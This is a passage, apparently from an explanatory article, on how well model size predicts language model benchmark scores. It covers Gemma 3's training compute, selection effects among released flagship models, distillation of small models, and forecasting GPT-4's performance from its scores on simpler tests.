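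The bias is smaller in real model families but still large. Google trained the 27B version of Gemma 3 on 14 trillion tokens and the 1B version on 2 trillion. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters but used 189 times as much training computation. By the same formula, its expected lead is 1.80 in log-odds, of which 1.13 comes from parameters and 0.67 from additional text. This split is rough because the formula assumes that doubling the parameters helps as much as doubling the data.

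Some differences between large and small models are harder to measure. A company's largest model is often its flagship and may get more attention from engineers and more expensive training after the base model is finished. A developer would also have little reason to release a trillion-parameter model that scored no higher than a 30-billion-parameter one, so the largest public models are disproportionately the successful ones. Liu and colleagues list such selection effects among the limits of their study.

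Developers also overtrain small models and train them on the outputs of larger ones, which narrows the gap in scores, but small models still can't store as much information. This may be one reason why size predicts scores much better on tests of obscure facts, where it accounts for about 91% of the variation across open models.

Scores on other tests can be a better guide than size. Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4's results on simpler benchmarks to predict how well it would carry out multi-step tasks. They fitted their formula only to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and didn't need to know how many parameters GPT-4 has.
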